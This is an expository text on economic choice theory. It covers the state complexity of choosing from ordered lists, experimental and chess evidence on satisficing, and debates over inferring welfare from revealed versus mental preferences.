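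Maximizing a strict preference over n options takes n − 1 states. The table shows how to do it with four options, and the same construction works for any number. Fewer states are not enough. Suppose the first item is x, which is not the best option. The automaton can't stop, because the best option may come later. It also can't be in the state it would have reached from another non-best option y. If the worst option came next and the list then ended, it would have to output x in one case and y in the other. So each of the n − 1 options other than the best leads to a different state.

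With two options, the maximizer needs n − 1 = 1 state, and she is a satisficer who finds only the better option satisfactory. With 100 options, she needs 99 states, while a satisficer still needs one.

We can count the states for any other procedure by asking which histories the person has to tell apart. Two histories can share a state if, for every way the list could continue, both lead to the same choice. A history that already settles the choice needs no state. If we group the remaining histories by shared state, the number of groups is the state complexity. Salant proves this by adapting the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result from computer science.

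McFadden's customer, who orders the second-cheapest wine, needs many states by this count. Suppose the wines cost $20, $25 and $40. Once he has read the two cheaper prices, he will order the $25 bottle whatever else is on the list. Before that, he has to distinguish between the six sets of prices he may have read: none, any one of the three, $20 and $40, or $25 and $40. He therefore needs six states, while always ordering his favourite wine would take two.

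Ties can save memory if the order of the list breaks them. The employer in the earlier example gives Adams and Baker an A, Clark a B, and Davis and Evans a C. She takes the first candidate with an A, or the last one if they all have a C. She can stop at Adams or Baker, and she can forget Davis and Evans because any later candidate replaces them. Clark is the only candidate she has to remember, so she needs two states instead of the four that a strict ranking of five people requires.

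Some choice rules cannot be carried out with a finite number of states. Suppose a shopper buys the product with the most advertisements and breaks ties in favor of the one advertised earliest. After ten advertisements for a, eleven for b would make her buy b, but after eleven for a they would not. She therefore needs a different state for every possible count. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee show that, for stopping rules on infinite sequences, a finite automaton can carry out any rule that a computer program can, because the chooser never needs to look beyond some fixed number of items. For example, if she takes the first of three products to appear three times, 27 states are enough, one for each combination of counts from 0 to 2.

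### Simpler procedures depend on order

Salant's main theorem has two parts:

- If a choice function makes the same choice from (a, b) and (b, a) for every pair of options, it needs at least n − 1 states.
- If its choices never depend on the order of a list of any length, and no strict preference rationalizes them, it needs at least n states.

So every procedure with fewer states than maximization is sensitive to order in at least one two-item list. Among procedures that satisfy Order Invariance, those that maximize a strict preference are simpler than all the others.

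To prove the first part, note that the automaton can stop after reading the first item for at most one of the n options. If it stopped at both x and y, it would choose x from (x, y) and y from (y, x). It also can't reach the same state after two different first items, a and b. Suppose it did, and that it chooses a from the pair in either order. On the list (a, b), it reads b in the shared state and outputs a. On the list (b, b), it reads the second b in that same state, so it would again output a, which is not on the list. Therefore, at least n − 1 first items must lead to different states.

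For the second part, suppose order never matters and n − 1 states are enough. We can show in four steps that a strict preference rationalizes the choices.

1. The n possible first items can't all lead to different states, so the automaton stops at exactly one of them. We call this option the best. Since order doesn't matter, the automaton chooses it from every list that contains it.
2. The other n − 1 options lead to n − 1 different states, which must include the initial state. We call the option that leads back to the initial state the worst. Reading it first leaves the automaton as it was, so adding it to a list never changes the choice.
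3. Take any list L without the best option. The automaton has not stopped, since the best option could still follow. Suppose it is in the state that it reaches after reading b alone. If the worst option came next and ended the list, the output would be b, as it is from b and the worst option alone. Adding the worst option doesn't change the choice, so b is also the choice from L. The state therefore records the current choice and nothing else.
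4. If x comes next, the new choice is the choice between the current one and x. So adding x either makes x the choice or changes nothing. Repeating an option doesn't matter either, because the automaton is in the same state after (a, a) as after a. Its choices therefore depend only on the set of options and satisfy property α, so a strict preference rationalizes them.

The second part applies to Luce and Raiffa's diner, Sen's tea-party guest and McFadden's customer. The order of the options doesn't affect their choices, but each has to remember something besides the option they would choose if the list ended at that point.

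### Does simplicity explain rational choice?

The theorem gives a reason to maximize a preference only to someone who already has a reason to ignore order. Salant's earlier paper, *Limited Computational Resources Favor Rationality* (2003), studied choice from sets, which have no order. It found that a choice function needs the least memory and computing power exactly when it is rationalizable. Once order can affect the choice, satisficing takes less memory than maximization, and the difference grows with the number of options, so a person with little memory has a reason to let order matter.

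A satisficer's choices may still be rationalizable if the order is fixed. If she always searches alphabetically, she uses one state, and a ranking reproduces all her choices from sets. An observer who sees only alphabetical lists could therefore conclude that she maximizes a strict preference. Maximizing a strict preference on lists in every order would take n − 1 states.

The order of a list can also make real maximization easier. If a search engine sorts results from best to worst, a maximizer can take the first one. Salant also considers a shopper who goes through products in order of price and likes each one more than the last up to some price, and less after that. She can stop as soon as a product is worse than the one before. The employer who stops at the first decline makes mistakes because her candidates come in alphabetical order, but her rule would find the best option on a list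 like the shopper's.

Choices can depend on order even when the procedure behind them is no simpler than maximization. Salant describes a person who takes the first conventional option that follows two unconventional ones in a row, or the last option if there is none. This takes three states, to track whether she has just seen no unconventional options, one, or at least two in a row. Maximization over four options also takes three states, but its choices don't depend on order.

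The number of states also leaves out other kinds of effort, such as finding the next option or working out how good it is. All strict rankings of the same options need the same number of states, so this measure can't explain why someone has one ranking rather than another.

### Making the best use of a few states

Suppose a person has only K states, too few to maximize her preference. Salant looks for the procedure that gives her the highest expected utility, assuming that each item on the list is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the list has the same chance of ending after every item.

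With one state, the best procedure is satisficing. The aspiration level is the expected utility of reading on, so the decision maker stops at the first option worth more than that.

With more states, the best procedure is satisficing with an aspiration level that depends on what she has seen. She picks K − 1 "pivotal" options to remember and starts with an initial aspiration level. When she meets a pivotal option, she remembers it and raises the level, because she now has something to fall back on. If she later meets a better pivotal option, she remembers that instead and raises the level again. She takes any other option that exceeds the current level and forgets the rest. If the list ends before she stops, she takes the last item or the pivotal option she remembers, whichever is better.

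For example, suppose a travel agent reads a list of flights. Each flight is poor (worth 0) with probability 50%, fair (60) with probability 25%, good (75) with probability 5%, or excellent (100) with probability 20%. After each flight, the list has a 20% chance of ending. We can calculate the best procedure for each number of states.

| States | Best procedure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the first good or excellent flight, or the last flight if there is none | 66.9 |
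| 2 | Do the same until a fair flight appears, then remember it and stop only for an excellent one | 72.1 |
| 3 | Take the best flight on the list | 73.3 |

The second state brings most of the improvement. With two states, the aspiration level starts at 72.1 and rises to 82.6 after a fair flight. A good flight is worth 75, so whether the agent books it depends on whether it appears before or after a fair one.

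| List | What happens | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| good, fair, poor | 75 exceeds 72.1, so the agent stops | good |
| fair, good, poor | the agent remembers the fair flight, and 75 is below 82.6 | fair |
| fair, poor, good | the list ends with a flight better than the fair one | good |

The agent chooses the good flight when it appears at the beginning or end of the list, but not in the middle. At the beginning, the aspiration level is still low, which creates a primacy effect (an advantage for early options). At the end, the agent has nothing better to wait for, which creates a recency effect (an advantage for late options).

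Adding an option can also make the agent worse off. From the list (good, poor), the agent books the good flight. Putting a fair flight at the front raises the aspiration level, and the agent ends up with the fair one. The choices therefore violate property α even if the order is fixed.

Default options have a similar effect. An agent who already holds a fair flight should set an aspiration level above that flight's value of 60, and may pass over a good flight in the hope of an excellent one. This is the best the agent can do with so few states, although an observer might take it for a bias towards the default.

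### Testing whether states are costly

This account of order effects assumes that people find additional states burdensome. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) tested that assumption with an online experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between two options, called arms. The first arm a participant tried gave 65 points every time. The other gave a fixed reward of 0, 65 or 100 points, each equally likely. After each round, the game had a 10% chance of ending.

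The best plan is to try the other arm in the second round and return to the first only if the other yields 0 points. At that point the game will last ten more rounds on average, so staying with the first arm is worth 650 points and trying the other is worth 745.

Carrying out this plan takes four states if the participant may start with either arm, because she has to remember which one she started with. If she always starts with the same arm, she needs only three and earns just as much. Never trying the other arm takes two states, or one if she always starts with the same arm. Pressing at random also takes one state.

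Each treatment had 60 participants, who each played 20 games. In one treatment, they had to keep track of what they had done and learned. The keys and the layout changed every round, so they couldn't rest a finger on the right key. In another treatment, the screen showed what each arm had paid.

Fewer than half of participants followed the best plan in a typical game when they had to keep track themselves, compared with up to 90% when the screen kept track for them. Among those who followed the best plan, almost everyone who kept track themselves always started with the same arm, but few of those helped by the screen did. This habit requires one fewer state and doesn't affect earnings, so it is hard to explain as confusion about the game.

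Banovetz and Oprea also gave some participants a distracting second task. These participants took twice as long to decide, but the procedures they used did not change systematically. So people seem to have simplified to avoid keeping track of states, not merely because the task was hard.

The burden of extra states may have less to do with memory than the word "state" suggests. Banovetz and Oprea describe an earlier experiment in which Oprea measured how much people would pay to avoid following rules with more states. Showing them the full history of events did not change that amount. They seemed to dislike having to respond to the same event in different ways more than having to remember what had happened.

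These results support the assumption that states are costly, but they do not test Salant's theorem, because the participants were not choosing from lists. The numbers of states are also not directly comparable, because an action in this experiment's automata depends only on the state, while the output in Salant's model also depends on the current item.

### Satisficing in chess

In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) look for satisficing in online chess. Here complexity means how hard a move is to evaluate, not how many states a procedure needs. They assume that players judge complex moves less accurately, and ask what happens to the other moves when one winning move becomes harder to judge.

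Suppose a player has three winning moves, a, b and c, and at first judges all three almost perfectly. The player has a one-third chance of choosing each, whether by taking the first satisfactory move in a random order or by comparing all three and taking the one that looks best. Now suppose a becomes so hard to judge that it looks worse than it is half the time and better the other half.

| Procedure | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
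|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, either procedure | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After the change, satisficing | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| After the change, maximizing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The satisficer considers option *a* first one time in three and now rejects it half the time, so it chooses *b* and *c* more often. The maximizer overestimates option *a* half the time and then prefers it to both *b* and *c*, so it chooses them less often.

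Salant and Spenkuch tested this prediction on about 227 million moves by 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. They used only endgames with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out whether each move wins, draws or loses. One measure of a move's complexity was its depth, the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side forces it as soon as possible and the other side delays it as long as possible. Another was its width, the number of replies available to the opponent. In a separate experiment with almost 4,000 players, people misjudged moves with greater depth or width more often.

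An increase of one standard deviation in the depth of a winning move lowered the chance that a player chose it by 13.9 percentage points. The other winning moves became more likely, as satisficing predicts. This also held in positions with at most ten legal moves and in games with long time limits. Among the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 recorded decisions, the test rejected maximization for more than 80%.

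Players may avoid deep moves because they want to win quickly, so Salant and Spenkuch also compared moves with the same depth but different widths. Among these, players chose wider moves less often, even though wider moves tended to win sooner and impatience should therefore have made them more popular.

The chess data are good evidence that people satisfice outside the laboratory, and satisficing is Salant's one-state procedure. But they don't show that players satisfice to use fewer states. They also can't show an order effect, because nobody observed the order in which the players considered their moves.

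### Other evidence that position matters

In 1981, American Airlines found that 53% of travel agents' bookings were for the first flight listed, and almost 92% were for a flight on the first screen. Salant opens his paper with these figures. American ran the reservation system, so it had a reason to list its own flights first. Smaller airlines accused it of doing so, and the US government began to regulate how such systems displayed flights.

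A satisficing agent would often book the first flight, but so would a maximizer if the system listed the best flights first. We can't tell these explanations apart from the percentages alone. We would need to see what agents book when the same flights appear in a different order.

Position also affects results in elections and contests. Salant cites a study of local elections in California in which candidates listed first won more often than expected, and those listed in the middle won less often. In figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest, later contestants tend to get higher scores. Rubinstein and Salant attribute this to judges becoming more generous as the contest goes on. Since the judges score every contestant, this recency effect doesn't come from a rule about when to stop.

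In an experiment by Liu and Simonson that Rubinstein and Salant describe, participants saw two products and kept one. They then saw eight more, one at a time, and each time decided whether to swap. At the end, they could buy the product they ended up with. Among those who bought, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second. If the products came in random order and position didn't matter, each position would account for 10% of purchases.

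The advantage for early products suggests that participants favoured whatever they already had, like the flat hunter with her bonus. A shortage of states doesn't obviously explain this result, because the procedure itself kept track of each participant's current choice, which is all that a maximizer needs to remember. Random mistakes don't explain it either, because they would favour later products. Someone who picks the better of two products 90% of the time would end up with the best product 90% of the time if it came last, but only 39% of the time if it came first and had to win nine comparisons.

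## What the derived preference says about the chooser

If someone's choices fit a ranking, it is natural to read the ranking as a record of what she wants. The inference has four steps:

1. Her choices satisfy property α.
2. So some preference relation reproduces them.
3. So she acts as if she were maximizing that relation.
4. So the relation shows what she wants.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by the theorem in the first section, and step 3 only rewords step 2. Step 4 adds a claim about her attitude to the options, whereas property α is a condition on choices alone.

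Rubinstein and Salant distinguish behavioural preferences, which reproduce a person's choices, from mental preferences, which are her own attitudes to the options. She can have a mental preference even when she has nothing to choose; for example, she may prefer summer to winter, or know what she would do as emperor of Rome. Rubinstein and Salant see no general reason why the two kinds of preference should coincide, though economists usually assume that they do.

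### When the two preferences differ

One reason the derived preference can differ from the chooser's own is that she may not see the options as the observer does. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, someone receives the files of two candidates, Adams and Baker, in alphabetical order. She ignores what is in the files and picks the first because she likes the top of a pile better than the bottom. An observer might conclude that she prefers Adams to Baker.

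If she always gets piles in alphabetical order, her choices satisfy α, and the ranking Adams ≻ Baker ≻ Clark reproduces them. One pile in reverse order would show that she does not choose by this ranking, because she would take the name that comes last alphabetically.

Changing the order does not help with Rubinstein and Salant's other example. Suppose we could measure a person's happiness exactly, and found that she always takes the option that makes her least happy. They suggest that she might have a mental problem, or follow a rule of thumb unrelated to her desires. Her choices satisfy α and do not change with the frame, but her behavioural preference is the exact reverse of her mental preference.

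Nobody has such a measure of happiness, and few people can be wrong this consistently. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) gives a milder case, in which a person decides whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to her well-being, and being drunk subtracts 2.

| | If sober | If drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 1 | −1 |
| Does not drink | 0 | −2 |

In either state, drinking is worth 1 more than not drinking. If she treats her state as something her decision won't affect, she drinks. But drinking makes her drunk, so she ends up with −1, when she could have had 0. If she makes the same mistake every time, her choices are consistent, and the preference derived from them ranks drinking above not drinking.

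### Ties that are not indifference

A preference relation with ties can mislead in another way. As we saw with choice from lists, it ranks all of a satisficer's satisfactory options equally, although she may value some more than others.

That is why Salant and Rubinstein suggest that a planner list the better options earlier, but the order of the unsatisfactory ones matters too. Suppose a chooser values four flats at 9, 7, 4 and 2, and her aspiration level is 5. If none of the available flats reaches that level, she takes the last one on the list.

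| Order of the list | Choice from all four | Choice from 7, 4, 2 | Choice from 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 9, 7, 4, 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 9, 7, 2, 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The planner can get her the best available flat from every set, without changing how she chooses, by listing the satisfactory flats from best to worst and the unsatisfactory ones from worst to best. Sorting all the flats from best to worst would give her the worst one whenever none is satisfactory. To draw up the right list, the planner has to know both her aspiration level and her opinion of the flats, and can't learn either from the ties.

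Some ties reflect indifference. The employer who gives Adams and Baker the same grade, and hires whichever she interviews first, considers them equally good. But her collected choices could also come from a satisficer who likes Baker much better than Adams.

### Summary, prediction and welfare

We can use a derived preference to summarize someone's choices in one frame, predict her choices in another, or judge which outcomes are better for her. A preference that works for one of these tasks may not work for the others. In the table, each derived preference comes from choices under a single order.

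| Chooser | Summary | Prediction in a new order | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who takes the top file | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Person who minimizes her happiness | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Satisficer with the list 9, 7, 2, 4 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Person who always takes what she likes best | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The satisficer's ranking under this list is 9 ≻ 7 ≻ 4 ≻ 2, which happens to match her own opinion of the flats. But if the landlord reverses the list, she chooses 7 over 9.

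To predict her choices perfectly, whatever order the flats come in, we need both the relation with ties and her rule for breaking them. Together they describe her procedure, but they don't include how she ranks the two satisfactory flats.

These distinctions matter to anyone who uses sales records. A shop that keeps its website unchanged can forecast from past purchases. If it plans to rearrange the products, it also needs to know how their order affects what customers choose. A regulator who asks whether the new arrangement is good for customers needs to know what they want, and purchases under either arrangement may not reveal this.

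### The "as if" defence

Osborne and Rubinstein call the "as if" reply from the first section the standard justification for modelling people as rational. It is a good answer to the objection that hardly anyone consults a ranking.

The defence supports only step 3, however. The satisficer and the happiness minimizer both act as if they maximized a relation, and the defence applies equally to both. Osborne and Rubinstein do not claim more for it, since their definition of rationality does not require a person's preferences to agree with her well-being.

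### Should economics concern choices only?

Another defence denies that there is a gap. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer oppose two claims associated with neuroeconomics. The first is that evidence from psychology or physiology can confirm or refute economic models. The second is that welfare analysis should use "true utility", which measures happiness, instead of "choice utility", which describes choices. In their view, economic models are about choices, and only evidence about choices bears on them. For example, an economist can use the gambles a person accepts, but not a medical examination, to estimate how much that person dislikes risk.

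If "better for her" means only "what she would choose", step 4 holds by definition. The happiness minimizer is then better off with whatever makes her least happy. This is consistent, but it is not what most people mean by "better off". The position is easier to defend as a way to summarize and predict choices than as an account of welfare.

Rubinstein and Salant reply that even the most basic welfare concept in economics depends on mental preferences. An outcome is Pareto inefficient if another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two friends each choose between messaging apps a and b. Writing each outcome as the first friend's app followed by the second friend's, both have the preference

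(a, a) ≻ (b, b) ≻ (a, b) ~ (b, a),

where ~ marks a tie. If the second friend uses a, the first chooses a, which shows that she prefers (a, a) to (b, a). If the second uses b, she chooses b, which shows that she prefers (b, b) to (a, b). But she never chooses between (a, a) and (b, b), because she cannot change her friend's app. Friends who both liked (b, b) best would behave in exactly the same way. An economist who says that two friends using b are stuck in the worse equilibrium therefore relies on a preference that nothing they do in the game reveals.

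One could instead define an outcome as inefficient if it is unstable, meaning that everybody would vote to leave it. Rubinstein and Salant answer that moving from (b, b) to (a, a) requires the other person to change too, so there may be no situation in which anyone makes that choice.

Their answer is convincing about choices within the game. A defender of choice-only economics could still ask one friend which app she would pick for both of them. Choice functions already include many hypothetical choices, so one more seems acceptable. But we would have to assume that she feels the same about the outcome whether she picks the app for her friend or finds that the friend already uses it. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper argues more generally that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and therefore already makes meaningful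 use of evidence other than choices.

### What the money pump supports

The money-pump argument from the first section concerns step 1. It gives people a reason to satisfy α, because a trader can repeatedly charge anyone who violates it for swaps that return them to the option they started with. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support step 4. The happiness minimizer satisfies α, so no trader can exploit her this way, but she still gets her worst option every time.

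Satisfying α in every frame does not protect people from a trader who controls the frame. Suppose a satisficer owns y, and both x and y are satisfactory, even after a small fee for swapping. The trader shows her the list (x, y), and she stops at x and pays for the swap. He then shows her the list (y, x), and she stops at y and pays to swap back. He can repeat this until she notices, even though her choices satisfy α under each fixed order.

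### Ranking options by what people never choose

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare that avoids step 4. They do not try to infer what a person wants. In their view, her choices can guide policy because they are her choices, whether or not they reflect some deeper objective. Bernheim (2008) also defends this position in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*.

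The difficulty is that choices can conflict when the frame changes. Bernheim and Rangel therefore rely only on comparisons that hold in all frames. They define a relation P* as follows:

x P* y if the person never chooses y, in any frame, from any set that contains x.

P* has no cycles if she chooses something from every finite set. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. Then she could not choose y from {x, y, z} because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. So she would choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

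P* need not be transitive, though. The traveller in the section on elimination takes hotel a over b, b over c, and c over a, but chooses a from all three. She never takes b when a is available, or c when b is available, so a P* b and b P* c. P* does not rank a and c, because she chooses c from that pair but a from all three. Salant and Rubinstein's relation, which is based only on choices from pairs, would contain a cycle here.

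P* also never overrules a choice. If she chooses y from a set in some frame, then no x in that set satisfies x P* y. No other relation with this property ranks more pairs. If such a relation ranks x above y, then she never chooses y when x is available, since the relation would overrule that choice. It follows that x P* y.

An option can count as acceptable even if the chooser never picks it from the set in question. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but leaves without any jam when there are thirty. P* does not rank strawberry jam against buying nothing, so a planner could defend either outcome by pointing to some of the shopper's choices.

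To apply the relation, we have to decide which features belong to the frame and which belong to the option. Bernheim and Rangel ask whether a feature would stay the same if a planner made the decision instead. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. But if a person chooses x over y today and would have chosen y over x yesterday, the time of choice belongs to the frame. If we treated "x chosen by her today" as a separate option, her choices would give the planner no guidance, because the planner can only offer x chosen by the planner.

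### What the relation gets right and wrong

We can compare P* with the mental preferences of several people from earlier sections. Clara, for example, thinks of pizza first, then curry, then soup, but likes curry best, then soup, then pizza.

| Chooser and frames | Pairs ranked by P* | Agreement with mental preference |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, all orders | each satisfactory option above each unsatisfactory one | correct but incomplete |
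| Satisficer, alphabetical order only | all pairs | can be wrong within either group |
| Clara, considering one, two or three dishes | curry above soup | correct but incomplete |
| Clara, always considering one dish | pizza above curry above soup | least favourite ranked first |
| Happiness minimizer, any frames | all pairs | entirely wrong |

P* is a correct guide to mental preference if, whenever y is really better than x, the chooser picks y from at least one set that contains x, in at least one frame. The satisficer meets this condition if we include all orders. If x and y are both satisfactory, she takes y when it comes first, and if both are unsatisfactory, she takes y from the pair when it comes last. The happiness minimizer does not meet the condition, because she never takes the better of two options in any frame.

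Adding frames therefore reduces the number of pairs that P* ranks, since each new frame is another chance for choices to conflict, but the remaining comparisons are less likely to be mistaken.

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice, so they would not accept agreement with mental preferences as the test. But they allow a planner to disregard choices made by people who misunderstand what is available. Their examples include American visitors to Britain who look left and then step in front of traffic coming from the right. These choices don't show that the visitors want to be hit, so a planner can disregard them and rely on the choices the visitors make when they notice the traffic.

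If we know when Clara considers only one dish, or only two of three, we can disregard those choices for the same reason. That leaves the choices she makes after considering every available dish, and P* recovers her whole mental preference from them, curry ≻ soup ≻ pizza.

This solution works for the happiness minimizer only if she misunderstands her options. If she understands them all and still picks the worst, Bernheim and Rangel have no ground for disregarding any of her choices. They count a choice as a mistake when the person probably misunderstands her options and the choice conflicts with those she makes in other situations, and the minimizer's choices never conflict. If she misunderstands her options in every situation, disregarding all her choices leaves none to judge her welfare by. Bernheim and Rangel then permit paternalism and suggest using the choices of similar people who do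 understand their options.

Asking a person which of her choices she stands by does not settle the matter, because her answer is another choice, made in its own frame. We could ask whether she stands by that answer, and then by the next, with no natural place to stop.

The relation also leads to a very permissive standard for markets. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if firms maximize profits in a competitive market and we disregard no choices, the outcome is efficient in the sense that no feasible alternative ranks above it under P* for every consumer. This result assumes almost nothing about consumers' behaviour, so it would hold even if every consumer chose so as to minimize their own happiness.

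### Modelling the procedure first

Rubinstein and Salant take the opposite approach in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. They assume that a person has one underlying ranking and that some process distorts it, so that she displays different rankings in different frames. An analyst proposes a model of the process, then looks for underlying rankings that could have produced all the displayed ones. If there are none, the analyst rejects the model.

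In Rubinstein and Salant's framework, a distortion function D assigns to each underlying ranking ≻ the set D(≻) of rankings that a person with that underlying ranking might display. If we observe a person displaying a set Λ of rankings, her underlying preference could be any ≻ such that Λ ⊆ D(≻). Ordinary revealed preference is the special case in which D(≻) contains only ≻ itself.

In their main example, someone always sees a, b and c in alphabetical order. Her choices fit c ≻ a ≻ b on Mondays and a ≻ c ≻ b on Fridays. P* ranks a and c above b but leaves a and c unranked against each other. But if she is a satisficer whose aspiration level varies, and she goes back to the best option when none is satisfactory, her Monday choices reveal her whole ranking.

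- She passes over a and takes c, so a is not satisfactory. Whether c is satisfactory or just the best of the rest, it must be better than a.
- From a and b, she takes a. Since a is not satisfactory, she must have looked at both and gone back to the better one, so a is better than b.

Her underlying ranking is therefore c ≻ a ≻ b. On Fridays she has a lower aspiration level and stops at a. The model would fail if her choices on Wednesdays fitted b ≻ a ≻ c, because the same reasoning would then imply that b is better than a, which contradicts Monday's choices.

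The inferences change if she takes the last option when none is satisfactory. With that rule, Monday's choices are impossible. If she passes over both a and b to reach c, neither is satisfactory, so she would take b when choosing from a and b alone.

For a satisficer of this kind, options ranked above the last one on the list are satisfactory and those ranked below it are not, because she chooses the last option only when she finds nothing satisfactory before it. In the earlier example, a, b, c and d are worth −1, −2, 1 and 3. When she considers them in alphabetical order, her choices fit c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a, so c must be satisfactory and a and b unsatisfactory. The analyst can conclude only that c is better than a and b. Her underlying ranking could place d anywhere, because she takes d whenever she reaches it.

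Both conclusions are correct. If we read c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a directly as her mental preference, we get six comparisons, two of which are wrong. The model of her procedure gives fewer comparisons here because it doesn't count the effects of order as evidence about value. With Monday's and Friday's choices, it gives more comparisons than P*.

Stated preferences can also serve as data. Suppose someone ranks three political parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. P* would rank only Centre above Right. If her errors are small enough to switch only parties next to each other in her true ranking, then any two parties with another between them in a report must be in the correct order. So Left is above Right (from the first report) and Centre is above Left (from the second), which makes her true ranking Centre ≻ Left ≻ Right.

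When the analyst has recorded the frame, a weaker assumption about the distortion may be enough. If highlighting a product can only make it more attractive, a customer who chooses an ordinary product over a highlighted one must really prefer it. The viewer in the section on recorded frames watches an unlabelled drama when the western has a label, so she likes the drama better.

### When every frame is misleading

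Rubinstein and Salant also construct a case in which a plausible model reverses P*. Someone displays the ranking c, b, a, d in one frame and d, b, a, c in another. She places b above a both times, so P* ranks b above a.

Now suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them in her true ranking. The two rankings order c and d differently, so one of them reverses their true order. Let c be truly better than d, so that the second ranking reverses them.

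Both a and b must then lie between c and d in her true ranking. If a were above c, the second ranking would reverse a and d without reversing a and c, which breaks the pattern. If a were below d, it would reverse c and a without reversing d and a, which also breaks the pattern. The same argument applies to b. So the second ranking is the reverse of her true ranking, which is c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d. If d is truly better than c, the same reasoning gives d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. Either way, she prefers a to b, although she never displays that preference.

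This pattern of mistakes is only a conjecture, and two rankings aren't enough reason to adopt it. But the example shows that agreement across frames isn't sufficient evidence of a mental preference. We also have to assume that the frames do not all mislead her about the same pair.

The happiness minimizer is the extreme case. Ordinary maximization fits her choices perfectly and implies that her underlying ranking is the one she displays. A model in which people always choose what they like least fits equally well and implies the reverse ranking. Rubinstein and Salant recommend keeping the candidate rankings from every model consistent with the data. If we keep both models, we cannot rank any pair of options for her. We could decide between them only with evidence other than her choices, such as what she says or how she seems to feel afterwards.

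### Objections and later replies

Rubinstein and Salant object to P* mainly because it typically ranks few pairs, and fewer as data accumulate. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some comparisons will remain open. They reply that P* comes close to the ordinary preference when choices conflict only slightly, and that a planner can refine it by disregarding choices based on misunderstanding. They also doubt that economists can agree on the true objectives behind inconsistent choices.

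The traveller's four hotel choices support that doubt. Akgün and Gerasimou explain them with three models, and the traveller's favourite hotel is different under each.

| Model | Ranking in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Shortlisting (second criterion) | c ≻ a ≻ b |
| Limited attention | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| Overwhelming choice | b ≻ c ≻ a |

Even within one model, an analyst may have to choose among many explanations. Akgün and Gerasimou keep only the explanations closest to rational choice, which sometimes eliminates hundreds of thousands for a single data set. The analyst imposes this rule, so it isn't evidence that the participants paid as much attention as possible.

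Another objection is to the assumption that there is an underlying preference to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize behavioural economists who try to remove errors from people's choices and satisfy the preferences that remain. They argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which they find problematic as both psychology and philosophy.

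The objection has some force against Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer. If she only ever checks whether a flat is good enough, she may have no opinion on which of two satisfactory flats is better, yet the model assigns her a complete ranking. But the employer who wants to hire a good candidate quickly would probably have an opinion on which candidate is better if she interviewed everyone. Whether there is a preference to recover may depend on the person and the kind of option.

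Dalton and Ghosal instead criticize P* because Bernheim and Rangel leave the frame out of welfare, even though a person's state of mind can affect both what she chooses and how well off she is. Suppose a customer can stay with her gas supplier or switch. She compares each option with what she is used to, and losses count three times as much as gains.

| | If used to the old supplier | If used to the new supplier |
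|---|---|---|
| Stays with the old supplier | 1 | −4 |
| Chooses the new supplier | 0.5 | 1.5 |

She keeps whichever supplier she is used to, so P* leaves the two unranked. But once she gets used to the new supplier, it is worth 1.5 to her and the old one only 1, so Dalton and Ghosal conclude that she would do better to switch.

In the drinking example, P* ranks alcohol above abstaining. Dalton and Ghosal prove that P* agrees with their measure of welfare if people who ignore how their choices affect their state of mind would choose the same way after taking those effects into account. They also show that the two ways of choosing usually lead to different choices. Their conclusion depends on comparing how good an option is in one state of mind with how good it is in another, and choices alone rarely permit that comparison.

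Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied cases in which the act of choosing itself affects well-being, through guilt, pride or anxiety. Suppose someone shares money with a stranger only because she would feel guilty about keeping it. If a planner gave her all the money, she might feel no guilt and be happier than if she had shared it herself. Her choice is then a poor guide to what the planner should do for her.

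Bernheim and colleagues found, in a laboratory experiment about redistributing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, that methods based on revealed preference mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the set of options they choose from. Letting people choose which set to face did not solve the problem, and reports of happiness and satisfaction were not enough on their own. The researchers propose a method that describes outcomes by the sensations they produce and combines evidence from choices with people's reports of how they feel.
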